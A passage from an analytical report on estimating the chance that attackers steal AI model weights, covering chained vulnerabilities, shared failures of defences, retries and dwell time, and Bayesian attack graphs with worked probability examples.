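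CVE-2024-9474 has a medium score because it requires administrator privileges, which an outsider can gain by exploiting CVE-2024-0012. If it required no privileges, all else equal, CVSS 4.0 would give it 8.7, near the top of the high range. The medium score is correct for a firewall on which CVE-2024-0012 no longer works, but misleading for one with both flaws.

FIRST's method for scoring chained flaws does not solve the problem here. It gives the pair a 9.3, the same as CVE-2024-0012 alone, because that flaw is both easier to exploit and more damaging by CVSS's measures. A team that sorted its flaws by score would fix CVE-2024-0012 at once and might leave CVE-2024-9474 for later. Palo Alto Networks evidently saw this danger, or at least knew of the attacks, because it gave CVE-2024-9474 its highest urgency rating despite the flaw's medium severity. Its advisory for CVE-2024-0012 also names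 CVE-2024-9474 as a flaw that an attacker could exploit next.

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-9474* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw at 6.9 (medium) under CVSS version 4.0 and 7.2 (high) under the older version 3. Part of the gap between a medium and a high rating therefore comes from the choice of scale, not from chaining.

The US government lists the flaw as known to be exploited, including in ransomware campaigns, according to the entry reproduced in GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database. Palo Alto Networks reported attacks on a limited number of management pages open to the internet. The pair of flaws is good evidence that one step can remove the main obstacle to another. However, none of these sources gives the share of attackers who exploited both flaws, or how often the second step worked after the first, so they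 don't provide a conditional likelihood.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Without such records, analysts have to estimate conditional likelihoods by judgement, and some people doubt that this can work. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a common mistake in which someone lists the stages that must come before an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. This method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

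The main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for US president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and put the chance of each at 50 percent at best, which gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent.

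Arbital's entry concedes that Trump's success does not prove the 2 percent estimate wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Its criticism is that a candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances in the last two should rise. Similarly, if an attacker has completed four difficult steps, either the attacker is more skilled than the analyst assumed or the company is less secure, and both make a fifth success more likely.

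According to the entry, even people who know they need conditional probabilities adjust them too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. They also overlook other ways of reaching a stage. And they prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones, so adding stages lowers the product of the probabilities whatever the true answer is, which gives a sceptic who wants a low answer a reason to add more.

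RAND's scale shows how much this preference for moderate numbers can change a product of probabilities. If six steps each have a 98 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all six succeed 89 percent of the time. That falls to 53 percent if each step has a 90 percent chance, and to 28 percent if each has an 81 percent chance, though all of these steps would score 5. The width of this highest band matters most when every step has to work. If an attacker needs only one of many vectors to succeed, the lowest band's width matters most.

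This error is the reverse of the one Tversky and Kahneman described, in which people who judge a chain as a whole tend to overestimate its probability. People who rate each step and then multiply can underestimate it if they have shaded each rating towards the middle. Comparing the two answers may at least reveal that something is wrong.

The entry quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy. He recommends giving up the method altogether and calls it "a doomed methodology". Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2016), disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply to Yudkowsky's criticism of his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman pointed out that his probabilities were already conditional and that he saw no alternative route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted the answer to be high,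 so he had no motive to add obstacles.

Kaufman accepted that it is very hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and he considered this a reason to take multi-step forecasts less seriously. He still thought breaking a forecast into steps was generally a good method. Businesses do it when they estimate how many people will pass through each stage of a sale, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the overall rate. He added that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, one of which was Kaufman's own disputed estimate.

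Kaufman's method is sound because the product of conditional likelihoods is exact, so any error must come from a badly estimated factor or an omitted route. His comparison with sales is less convincing, because a business can count the customers who reach each stage. An analyst of weight theft has no such counts and must imagine an attacker's position after several successes, which is where Yudkowsky expects people to go wrong.

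Companies can measure some of these odds instead of imagining them. To estimate how likely an attacker with an ordinary employee's account is to reach the protected servers, a company can give its own testers such an account and count how often they succeed. If they succeed in 12 of 20 exercises, the estimate is 60 percent. With so few exercises, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, and a state's best operators may do better than the company's testers. But even 36 percent is more than three times the 10 percent estimated for an attacker who starts without an account.

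## Reused footholds, shared weaknesses and retries

Multiplying conditional likelihoods gives the correct chance of theft for an attacker who works through a fixed list of steps and tries each one once. But a password that opens one system may open five more, two defences may fail for the same reason, and an intruder who fails can try again. These possibilities change the chance of theft even if the rating of each vector stays the same.

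### One flaw used twice

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) proposed measuring a network's security by the number of different zero-days an attacker would need to reach a given target. Each flaw counts only once, however often it appears on a route, because an attacker who finds it can use it on every machine that runs the affected program.

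Their example is a network of two machines. Machine 1 runs a web server and a remote-login service, and outsiders can connect to both. Machine 2 runs the same remote-login service, but a firewall blocks connections to it from outside. None of the programs has a known flaw, so an ordinary scan would find the network secure. An outsider with zero-days could still take over machine 2 in three ways:

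- break into machine 1 through the web server, then into machine 2 through remote login;
- break into both machines through remote login;
- defeat the firewall, then break into machine 2 through remote login.

Each route has two steps, but the one that uses remote login twice needs only one zero-day. Wang and colleagues define k as the smallest number of different zero-days on any route to the target, so here k is 1. If machine 1 accepts remote logins only from approved addresses, an outsider must also get past that filter. Every route then needs at least two different zero-days, and k rises to 2.

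Wang and colleagues chose to count flaws because they thought the discovery of zero-days too erratic for any particular statistical model. Some invented probabilities show what the count can reveal. Suppose that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of holding a zero-day for each of the four programs (the web server, the remote-login service, the firewall and the filter), and that these chances are independent. Without the filter, the remote-login flaw is enough by itself, so the attacker succeeds 5 percent of the time. With the filter, the attacker needs that flaw and at least one of the other three:

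0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) = 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

An analyst who assumed that each break-in through remote login needed its own flaw would get 0.7 percent for the network without the filter too. That is a seventh of the true figure, and it would make the filter seem almost useless.

The metric also shows when a defence adds little. Without the filter, running different remote-login software on the two machines would raise k from 1 to 2. With the filter, k would stay at 2, because an attacker could still go through the web server.

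As a measure of risk, k is crude because it treats all zero-days as equally hard to obtain. A network that an attacker can compromise with two zero-days that are easy to obtain may be less secure than one that requires a single, very rare zero-day. It is also hard to calculate k. Wang and colleagues proved that finding its exact value is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network, although checking whether k exceeds a small threshold is feasible. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add that the original method needs a complete attack graph, a diagram of the access states an attacker can reach and the steps between them.

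### How far stolen logins can spread

Many attackers don't need a second flaw, because a foothold on one machine lets them act as the people who use it. When an employee logs in, the computer stores a credential that lets it act for the employee on other systems, and an intruder who controls the computer can use that credential too. If the employee has administrative rights on other machines, the intruder can probably take over those machines and find more credentials there.

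In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) called this an identity snowball attack and estimated how far it could spread inside one large organisation. The three Microsoft researchers used 8.5 days of login records from March 2007, which covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They combined these with records of which accounts and groups had administrative rights on which machines to build an attack graph with about 4.5 million links, each meaning that control of one thing gives control of another.

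They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in during the period, and traced what an intruder could reach from each. From 981 of them, an intruder could take over more than 1,000 other machines. (The researchers withheld exact numbers above 1,000 for confidentiality.) In a separate test on 100 machines, they assumed that each computer deleted an employee's credential immediately after login, which makes the attack much harder. From the median machine, an intruder could still reach more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

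Heat-ray is software that suggests which rights and logins to remove. The researchers ran it for ten rounds and accepted 1,745 of its 9,000 suggestions, which took less than three hours. They drew a fresh random sample of 1,000 starting machines each time. The number that led to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten. The first drop came mainly from removing administrative rights that some machines had given to groups with thousands of members.

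These figures describe possible attacks in one organisation almost two decades ago. Every link in the graph is assumed to work every time, although Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge that firewalls or separate networks would sometimes stop an intruder. A thousand machines were only about 0.5 percent of the total and may not have included the most sensitive ones.

The study still points to a likely error in rating vectors separately. RAND's definition of success excludes a break-in on a random device with no useful permissions. An expert who looked only at each laptop's own permissions might therefore exclude most laptops. But in the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, an attacker could have started a much larger intrusion from nearly every machine in use.

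### Costs that attackers pay once

Attackers can also reuse tools and access from one operation to the next. RAND notes that people commonly judge an attack's feasibility by estimating its full cost, including the development of any new tools. For a state that already has the tools, one more attack costs much less.

Suppose a state spends $5 million to find a way into a widely used product, and each use costs another $50,000. The first attack costs $5.05 million, about half of the largest OC4 budget. Every later attack costs $50,000, which even an OC3 group could afford. An analyst who compared each target's value with $5.05 million would wrongly conclude that most were not worth attacking.

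Reuse has a limit, because each attack gives defenders another chance to discover the tool. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the tool works only against organisations that have not installed the fix. A state may therefore save its best tools for a few important targets. Its attacks on ordinary companies would then be less likely to succeed than its full capacity suggests, but this would do little to protect a developer whose model weights were one of those targets.

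Criminals share footholds as well as tools. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 10 percent of intrusions, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often one by a different group. The figure for ransomware was 30 percent, up from 15 percent the year before. The median time between the first break-in and the handover to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The group that does the damage may therefore have skipped the entry step, so a rating of how well it could carry out that step is a poor guide to its chances of success.

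### Defences that fail together

Several defences can fail from a shared cause, just as several steps of an intrusion can succeed because of one foothold. A developer may protect its weights with two barriers that look separate but rely on the same login service, so an attacker who takes over the service defeats both.

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps so that it can keep running if one fails, but the same manufacturing defect could disable both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to group components that have a high potential to fail for the same reason, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. In the NRC's experience, an increased potential for shared failure is often a large part of what makes a deficiency at a plant serious.

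The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables the whole group at once. The remaining failures are independent. If each of two barriers fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)².

Suppose that each barrier fails 1 percent of the time. If all failures were independent, both would fail 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of failures are shared, the answer is

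0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 925.

The shared failures make a double failure almost eleven times as likely. But each barrier still fails exactly 1 percent of the time, so rating the barriers one at a time would not reveal the change. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, leaves out the second term, which would give a risk of 1 in 1,000.

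RAND's security levels rely heavily on independent barriers. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. With the same invented figures, the chance that every layer fails would be:

| Security level | Layers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| SL4 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
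| SL5 | 8 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 |

In this model, layers beyond the second add almost no protection, because the shared cause disables every layer 1 time in 1,000. A developer with two layers would gain more by cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth, which would reduce the chance of a double failure to about 1 in 5,050.

RAND anticipates part of this problem. It defines layers as independent if the security team believes each would stay secure even if an attacker completely defeated all the others. Testers must examine each layer separately, and a failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system's security. These rules exclude layers that protect one another, where breaking the first opens the second. But two layers could each survive the other's failure and still depend on the same administrator or hardware supplier. The tests might reveal such a weakness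 only if the testers thought to attack the administrator or the supplier.

RAND gives an example of a shared cause in its advice on software changes. At SL3, two people must approve any update to sensitive code. An attacker who controlled both people's computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so other employees have time to notice and block the change.

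The beta-factor model is too simple for four or eight layers because it allows only for one layer failing by itself or all of them failing together. In practice, a flaw might defeat three layers out of eight. An NRC handbook also lists more detailed models that can allow for such partial failures. With one of those models, extra layers would probably be worth more than in the table.

Unlike pump failures, however, attacks are deliberate, and an attacker looks for one weakness that defeats several defences. Even if a developer knew how often its layers had failed together by accident, that fraction could understate how often they would fail together under attack.

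### Averages over strong and weak targets

The target's overall security can also be a shared cause. A company that is slow to install updates may also be careless with passwords and monitoring, while one with a good security team may do well at all three. An average rating across companies hides this correlation.

Suppose that half of all targets are weak and half are strong. Each step of an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against a weak target and 10 percent of the time against a strong one. The average is 50 percent, which is a score of 3 on RAND's scale. If an attack needs four steps in a row, an analyst who uses the average would calculate 0.5⁴, or 6 percent. The true figure for a randomly chosen target is

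0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.33, or 33 percent.

If the attacker needs only one of the four steps to work, the average success rate gives a 94 percent chance of success (1 − 0.5⁴). The true chance is 67 percent, because all four attempts fail against about two-thirds of the strong targets.

| What the attacker needs | Every target at 50% | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 6% | 33% |
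| At least one of four | 94% | 67% |

In this example, no step makes another easier. The steps are independent against any one company, and the dependence arises only because the analyst doesn't know which kind of company the target is. Each success is evidence that the target is weak, so the likelihood of success, given that all earlier steps succeeded, rises from 50 percent for the first step to 82 for the second, 89 for the third and 90 for the fourth.

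For two steps, a short formula gives the size of the effect. If m is the average chance of success and v is its variance across targets (the average squared distance from m), then

P(both succeed) = m² + v,

P(at least one succeeds) = 2m − m² − v.

Here m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, so variation between targets raises the chance that both steps succeed by 16 percentage points, from 25 to 41 percent. It lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by the same amount, from 75 to 59 percent.

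An attack with several routes of several steps each combines the two effects. With two separate routes of two steps each, the average rating of 50 percent gives a 44 percent chance that at least one route works. The true chance is 49 percent, so the errors nearly cancel. Ignoring variation between targets therefore distorts the estimate most when an attack has few routes and many steps. With a single route of eight steps, the average gives a 0.4 percent chance, while the true chance is 22 percent.

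The Heat-ray study found a gap within one organisation comparable to the difference between 90 and 10 percent. Before the changes, 98 percent of the sampled machines could lead to a very large intrusion, and afterwards only 4 percent could. Two companies of the same size and in the same business could differ just as much if only one had cleaned up its administrative rights.

The 33 percent figure is useful to a government that wants to know how exposed an industry is, but a developer should use what it knows about its own defences. Four steps in a row succeed 66 percent of the time if those defences are weak and only 0.01 percent of the time if they are strong. RAND's scores describe an average company, so a developer cannot use them to work out which figure is closer to its own.

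### Retries and eviction

An intruder with a foothold can often retry a failed step without restarting the whole operation. The main risk to the intruder is eviction, in which the defender detects them and removes their access.

Suppose that each try has a 20 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of eviction. The other 75 percent of the time, the try fails but nobody notices, so the intruder tries again. If S is the chance of eventual success, then

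S = 0.20 + 0.75 × S, which gives S = 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80, or 80 percent.

An attacker's chance of eventual success is the chance of success per try divided by the sum of the chances of success and eviction per try. A step that usually fails can therefore be very likely to succeed eventually, provided that failed tries rarely lead to eviction. On RAND's scale, a single try would score 1 and the whole series would score 4.

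RAND's scores cover whole operations, so they should include retries. An expert who pictured only one attempt would have given too low a score.

The same formula shows how much detection can achieve. If the chance of eviction rises from 5 to 20 percent per try, the chance of eventual success falls from 80 to 50 percent. The benefit grows with the number of steps, because the intruder has to avoid eviction during each of them:

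| Conditions | One step | Four steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 20% | 0.2% |
| Retries, 20% chance of eviction per try | 50% | 6% |
| Retries, 5% chance of eviction per try | 80% | 41% |

This supports the defender's view that long chains are hard to complete. Each extra step halves the intruder's chance of reaching the target when detection is good, but reduces it by only a fifth when detection is poor. Multiplying the single-try figures would understate the risk by a factor of about 40 with good detection and 250 with poor detection.

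The calculation could overstate the intruder's chances, since retrying won't help if the target lacks the necessary weakness. Repeated failures may also attract attention, so the chance of eviction could rise with each try.

It could also understate them because it treats eviction as the end of the operation. An intruder who has spread to hundreds of machines, as in the Heat-ray study, may lose one foothold and continue from another. Even an intruder who loses every foothold keeps what they learned about the network, which could make a second operation easier.

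### How long intruders stay undetected

Dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before detection, gives some idea of how likely eviction is. Kutscher reports that the median in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. That is still far below the 2015 median of 146 days, according to a news article reposted on the site Fixed Intel. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of the 2025 cases, up from 43 percent the year before.

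However, the median was 122 days for both espionage and cases in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as IT workers. Some spies used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor, and they stayed for nearly 400 days.

These medians can be roughly converted for use in the retry formula. If an intruder makes one try a day, the daily chance of detection is constant, and detection leads to immediate eviction, a median of 14 days corresponds to a daily detection chance of about 5 percent, the same as in the first retry example.

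| Median dwell time | Daily chance of detection | Eventual success at 20% per try | Eventual success at 2% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 21% | 49% | 9% |
| 14 days | 5% | 81% | 29% |
| 122 days | 0.6% | 97% | 78% |

Dwell time beyond two weeks adds little to the chance that an easy step succeeds, because the intruder would probably have succeeded by then anyway, but it greatly increases the chance for a hard step. A step that works only 2 percent of the time would eventually succeed in more than three-quarters of intrusions with the dwell time typical of spies.

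Mandiant's medians are an imperfect guide to the chance of eviction. They cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, so the most successful spies may be missing. Ransomware groups also reveal themselves when they demand payment, so a short dwell time may mean that the attackers had finished rather than that the defender was quick. For both reasons, the overall median of 14 days probably makes detection look better than it is for a developer worried about quiet theft by a state. However, the victims were organisations of many kinds, and a developer with SL3 or SL4 protections should detect intruders sooner than most of them.

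Detecting an intruder also doesn't guarantee removing them. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives standard clean-up efforts. Many organisations keep network records for only 90 days, so if they discover an intruder who arrived a year earlier, they may be unable to tell how the intruder got in or which other machines are affected.

A developer can improve its odds by slowing the last step, copying the weights out. The weights of frontier models can take up terabytes, and RAND's SL4 limits how quickly any data can leave the protected systems that hold them. RAND suggests a hardware-enforced yearly limit of about 5 percent of the size of the weights, so a full copy would take 20 years. It warns that a compressed or partial copy might be almost as useful to a thief, and it advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. If a developer instead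 based the limit on the full size, a thief who needed a tenth of the data would have to remain undetected for two years.

If the chance of detection is constant, fewer than 2 percent of intruders would last that long with a median dwell time of 122 days, and 28 percent would with a median of 400 days. The limit also protects only the copies of the weights behind it. One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is finding an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data, and an intruder who found the weights that way would not have to wait.

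## Calculating combined likelihood with attack graphs

An operation against model weights may have several entry points that lead to the same later steps, and footholds that make some of those steps easier. The formula for alternative routes and the formula for chains of steps each cover only part of such an operation. An attack graph shows where routes split and rejoin, so an analyst can apply the right formula at each point and calculate a single combined likelihood.

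### States and steps

An attack graph consists of access states and steps. An access state is something the attacker may gain, such as an employee's account or control of a server. A step is an action that uses states the attacker already has to gain a new one. Arrows run from each state to the steps that need it, and from each step to the state it produces.

A step can succeed only if the attacker has everything it requires, such as a connection to a server and a password for it. The attacker reaches a state, such as control of that server, if any one of the steps leading to it succeeds. Computer scientists therefore call steps AND nodes and states OR nodes.

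Attack graphs grew out of attack trees, which use the same two rules. A tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways to achieve it, then the ways to achieve each of those. Its branches never rejoin, so a step that serves two routes appears twice, as if it were two steps. A graph shows the step once, with arrows to everything that depends on it.

Many attack graphs, like Heat-ray's, show only what is possible. Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, turned such graphs into estimates by giving each step a conditional likelihood. The calculation then works from the entry points to the target:

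1. Give the starting state, outside the organisation, a likelihood of 100 percent.
2. For each step, multiply the chance that the attacker holds everything it needs by the step's conditional likelihood.
3. For each state, find the chance that at least one of the steps leading to it succeeds.
4. Continue until the target has a likelihood.

Starting the calculation at 100 percent assumes that an attack takes place. Homer and colleagues also assume a dedicated attacker who tries every route in the graph. An estimate of the chance of theft in a given year would have to account for the chance that nobody attacks or that an attacker gives up early.

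### An example with RAND's scores

The midpoints of RAND's bands for OC2 can serve as illustrative inputs: 70 percent for social engineering, 50 percent for exposed credentials, 50 percent for expanding access and 30 percent for finding a less secure copy of the weights. Suppose that social engineering and exposed credentials succeed or fail independently, and that success with either gives the attacker a foothold. The attacker needs the foothold to expand access, and needs the wider access to find the copy.

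| State | Calculation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Starting point | 100% |
| Foothold | 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) | 85% |
| Wider access | 0.85 × 0.5 | 42.5% |
| Copy of the weights | 0.425 × 0.3 | 12.75% |

An analyst who looked only at the most likely single route, through social engineering, would calculate a likelihood of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 percent. That is too low because it ignores the exposed credentials.

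The formula for independent alternatives overstates the combined likelihood when routes share steps. Applied to the two routes here, at 10.5 and 7.5 percent, it gives 17.2 percent, which is too high. Both routes use the same attempt to expand access and the same search for a copy, but the formula counts those steps twice, as if the attacker had a fresh chance at each. An attacker who deceives an employee and also finds a password, but then cannot expand access, fails on both routes.

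Deciding whether two routes share a step requires a judgement about the target. If the password and the employee's account opened different parts of the network, the attacker might get two separate chances to expand access. If so, the routes would share only the search for a copy, and the combined likelihood would be 15.4 percent.

Suppose wider access makes the copy much easier to find, so that the last step succeeds 70 percent of the time instead of 30. The combined likelihood rises to 0.425 × 0.7, or 29.75 percent. In this example, changing one conditional likelihood affects the result far more than choosing between the best route and the exact calculation.

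The graph also helps with choosing defences. With the original figures, eliminating exposed credentials would lower the result from 12.75 to 10.5 percent, and eliminating social engineering would lower it to 7.5 percent. Halving the chance of expanding access would lower it further, to 6.4 percent, because every route depends on that step.

These figures are not forecasts of theft, because RAND's scores do not describe a protected AI developer and the width of the bands alone would allow a result anywhere from 6 to 22 percent. The example also treats the scores as conditional likelihoods. If they are inclusive, as the published definitions suggest, the combined likelihood is the 30 percent for finding a copy.

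### When routes share steps

Homer and colleagues use a simple case to show how large the error from shared steps can become. An attacker must first complete one step with a 50 percent chance of success. Any one of five further steps, each also at 50 percent, then leads to the target. The exact answer is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48, or 48 percent.

The attacker fails at the first step half the time, so the combined likelihood of success cannot exceed 50 percent. Treating the five routes as independent gives 76 percent because it ignores their shared first step.

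The error reverses when a step needs several states at once. Ignoring their shared cause then makes the estimate too low, as it does with defences that fail together.

A larger example from Homer and colleagues has both alternatives and chains. A company's database server accepts connections only from its web server and its employees' workstations. The web server, the workstations and the database server each have one known flaw, with conditional likelihoods of 20, 90 and 60 percent. The attacker can exploit the workstation flaw only if an employee visits a malicious website, which happens 80 percent of the time, or a website the attacker has taken over.

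An outsider cannot connect to the database server at all, so the flaw there has a stand-alone likelihood of zero. But the attacker takes over the web server 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent of cases, they take over a workstation 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the time. The chance of reaching and then exploiting the database server is therefore

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72) × 0.6 = 0.47, or 47 percent.

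Homer and colleagues calculated how this would change if the company fixed one of the flaws or blocked connections from the workstations to the database:

| Machine taken over | No change | Web server fixed | Database server fixed | Workstations fixed | Connections blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Database server | 47% | 43% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Workstations | 74% | 72% | 74% | 0% | 74% |

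Fixing the workstations protects the database almost as well as fixing the database server, which would have to be taken out of service for a while. Rating each flaw separately could not have shown this, because the benefit depends on which machines can connect to which.

In this example, the routes overlap because a compromised web server can also help the attacker infect workstations. Ignoring that overlap would change the 47 percent figure by less than one percentage point, since most attackers who reach a workstation do so without the web server. The size of the error depends on how much of each route is shared, so an analyst cannot apply a standard correction.

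### Conditional probability tables

A Bayesian network can describe a step that is possible without a foothold but easier with one, which the two rules for combining nodes cannot do. The network is a diagram of uncertain events. Each event has a conditional probability table, which lists its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that directly affect it. An attack graph with these tables is called a Bayesian attack graph.

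Liu and Man modelled attacks on computer networks in this way in 2005, attaching probabilities to the arrows between states. Frigault, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network*, attached them to the exploits instead, because published severity scores rate individual flaws. In one of their examples, exploits A and B each succeed 30 percent of the time, and either one allows an attempt at exploit C:

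| A succeeded | B succeeded | Chance that C succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% |

At least one of A and B succeeds 51 percent of the time, so the chance that C succeeds is 0.51 × 0.4, or 20.4 percent.

The same kind of table can show that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of reaching the servers without an employee's account and a 60 percent chance with one, as in the earlier two-step example. Frigault and Wang (2008) proposed Bayesian networks for these cases, in which exploiting one flaw makes another easier to exploit. Earlier methods usually treated the ratings of separate flaws as independent.

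Frigault and colleagues also considered attackers who exploit the same flaw repeatedly. Later attempts may be easier even if the graph has no arrow between the machines involved. Their dynamic version of the network has a copy for each time period, with links from one period to the next. Once an attacker has exploited a flaw, its chance of exploitation in the next period becomes 100 percent. They call this a simple choice and accept that more realistic ones exist. The assumption would be wrong after the defender had fixed the flaw.

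Their evidence consists of small worked examples. In one, two chained flaws with likelihoods of 64 and 85 percent have a combined likelihood of 54 percent. The examples show that the method can represent how one exploit makes a second easier, but they don't measure how much easier it really becomes.

### Updating the graph after a breach

A Bayesian attack graph can also account for what defenders discover during an intrusion. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) gives an example with two routes to a file server. The administrator puts the chance of a remote attack at 70 percent. If one occurs, the attacker has an 85 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in the file-transfer software and a 70 percent chance of exploiting another in the remote-login software. Exploiting the remote-login flaw always leads to full control of the server,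 while exploiting only the file-transfer flaw does so 65 percent of the time.

Before any sign of trouble, the chance that an attacker controls the server is 61 percent. If the administrator then discovers that someone does control it, the other likelihoods change too:

| Event | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A remote attack is under way | 70% | 100% |
| The attacker exploited the file-transfer flaw | 60% | 88% |
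| The attacker exploited the remote-login flaw | 49% | 81% |

The 81 percent comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The attacker exploits the remote-login flaw 49 percent of the time and always gains control when that happens. Dividing 0.49 by 0.61, the chance of gaining control by any means, gives about 0.81.

Evidence of an attacker's progress also changes the likelihood of later steps. In the OC2 example, the chance of theft is 12.75 percent before the operation starts, 15 percent once the attacker has a foothold and 30 percent once they have wider access. A security team that discovered an intruder with wider access would badly underestimate the danger if it still used the 12.75 percent figure.

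Poolsappasit and colleagues applied the method to a test network of eight machines with more than 20 possible attack scenarios. They supposed that defenders had found two signs of an attack on the mail server. Most of the other likelihoods rose by different amounts, and the administrator's machine became a much more likely target. Because the signs of attack were hypothetical, the exercise shows how the calculation behaves but doesn't test whether real intruders would have moved to that machine.

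The paper's formula treats multiple pieces of evidence as independent. But two alerts on the same mail server could easily have one cause, such as an intruder using a single password. Counting them as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of counting a shared step twice. A full Bayesian calculation avoids this if the graph includes the shared cause.

### Loops

Attackers can move back and forth between machines, so attack graphs often contain loops. Ordinary Bayesian networks do not allow loops, because each event's probability must depend on events that come before it.

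Suppose that an outsider has a 50 percent chance of breaking into machine X directly and a 30 percent chance of breaking into machine Y. From either machine, the chance of taking over the other is 80 percent. All these attempts are independent, and the figures are invented. The attacker can reach X directly or through Y, so the chance of controlling X is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.62, or 62 percent.

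The same reasoning gives 58 percent for Y. Simpler treatments of the loop go wrong:

| Treatment | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 62% | 58% |
| Each machine's total feeds into the other's | 80% | 75% |
| Leave out moves from Y to X | 50% | 58% |
| Leave out moves from X to Y | 62% | 30% |

In the second row, X's likelihood of compromise includes attacks through Y, and Y's includes attacks through X. An attacker who starts on X, moves to Y and returns to X gains nothing by returning, but the calculation counts the return as another way of reaching X. Deleting one of the links stops the double counting but also removes a real route, so no single deletion gives the right likelihood for both machines.

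Poolsappasit and colleagues exclude loops because returning to a state gives the attacker no additional power. However, another attacker may use the link that closes the loop to reach a machine for the first time. Wang, Islam and colleagues had already proposed a way to calculate likelihoods in graphs with loops, but Homer and colleagues criticised it for treating the routes to a state as independent.

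To handle loops, Homer and colleagues trace every path that passes through a loop without visiting any state twice. They then calculate the chance that at least one of these paths works, allowing for the steps the paths share. This gives the same answer as redrawing the graph without loops, but avoids building the redrawn graph, which can become enormous.

Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, distinguish loops by whether an attacker can enter them and from where. An attacker cannot enter some loops because each step requires the other to have happened first. If an attacker can enter a loop at only one state, the link back to that state adds nothing to the likelihood of reaching it. If there are several entrances, as in the example of X and Y, every link may affect the likelihoods. Their program handles all these cases without deleting links, by ignoring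 any path that revisits a state.

It reproduced Homer and colleagues' results for the company with the database server. This helps check the arithmetic, but both sets of figures depend on the same assumptions about the attacker.

### Tests on real servers

Homer and colleagues also applied their method to Windows servers in a department of Kansas State University. They compared a machine that had 67 known flaws in four applications, 62 of them in Firefox, with one that had four flaws in two applications. The calculated likelihoods were 99 and 89 percent, a surprisingly small difference. Most of the department's machines had at least a dozen routes, which pushed their likelihoods close to 100 percent.

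The system administrator thought that ten flaws in one application posed less risk than ten flaws in ten applications. An attacker who doesn't know how to exploit Firefox gains little from finding more flaws in it. The researchers therefore added a shared cause for each application, which is whether the attacker can exploit it at all. This changed the results to 98 percent for ten applications and 73 percent for one, which fitted the administrator's view better.

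The same change raises the estimate for an attacker who must exploit one flaw on two machines in turn. If the attacker has a 60 percent chance of exploiting the flaw, the estimate rises from 36 percent to about 60 percent.

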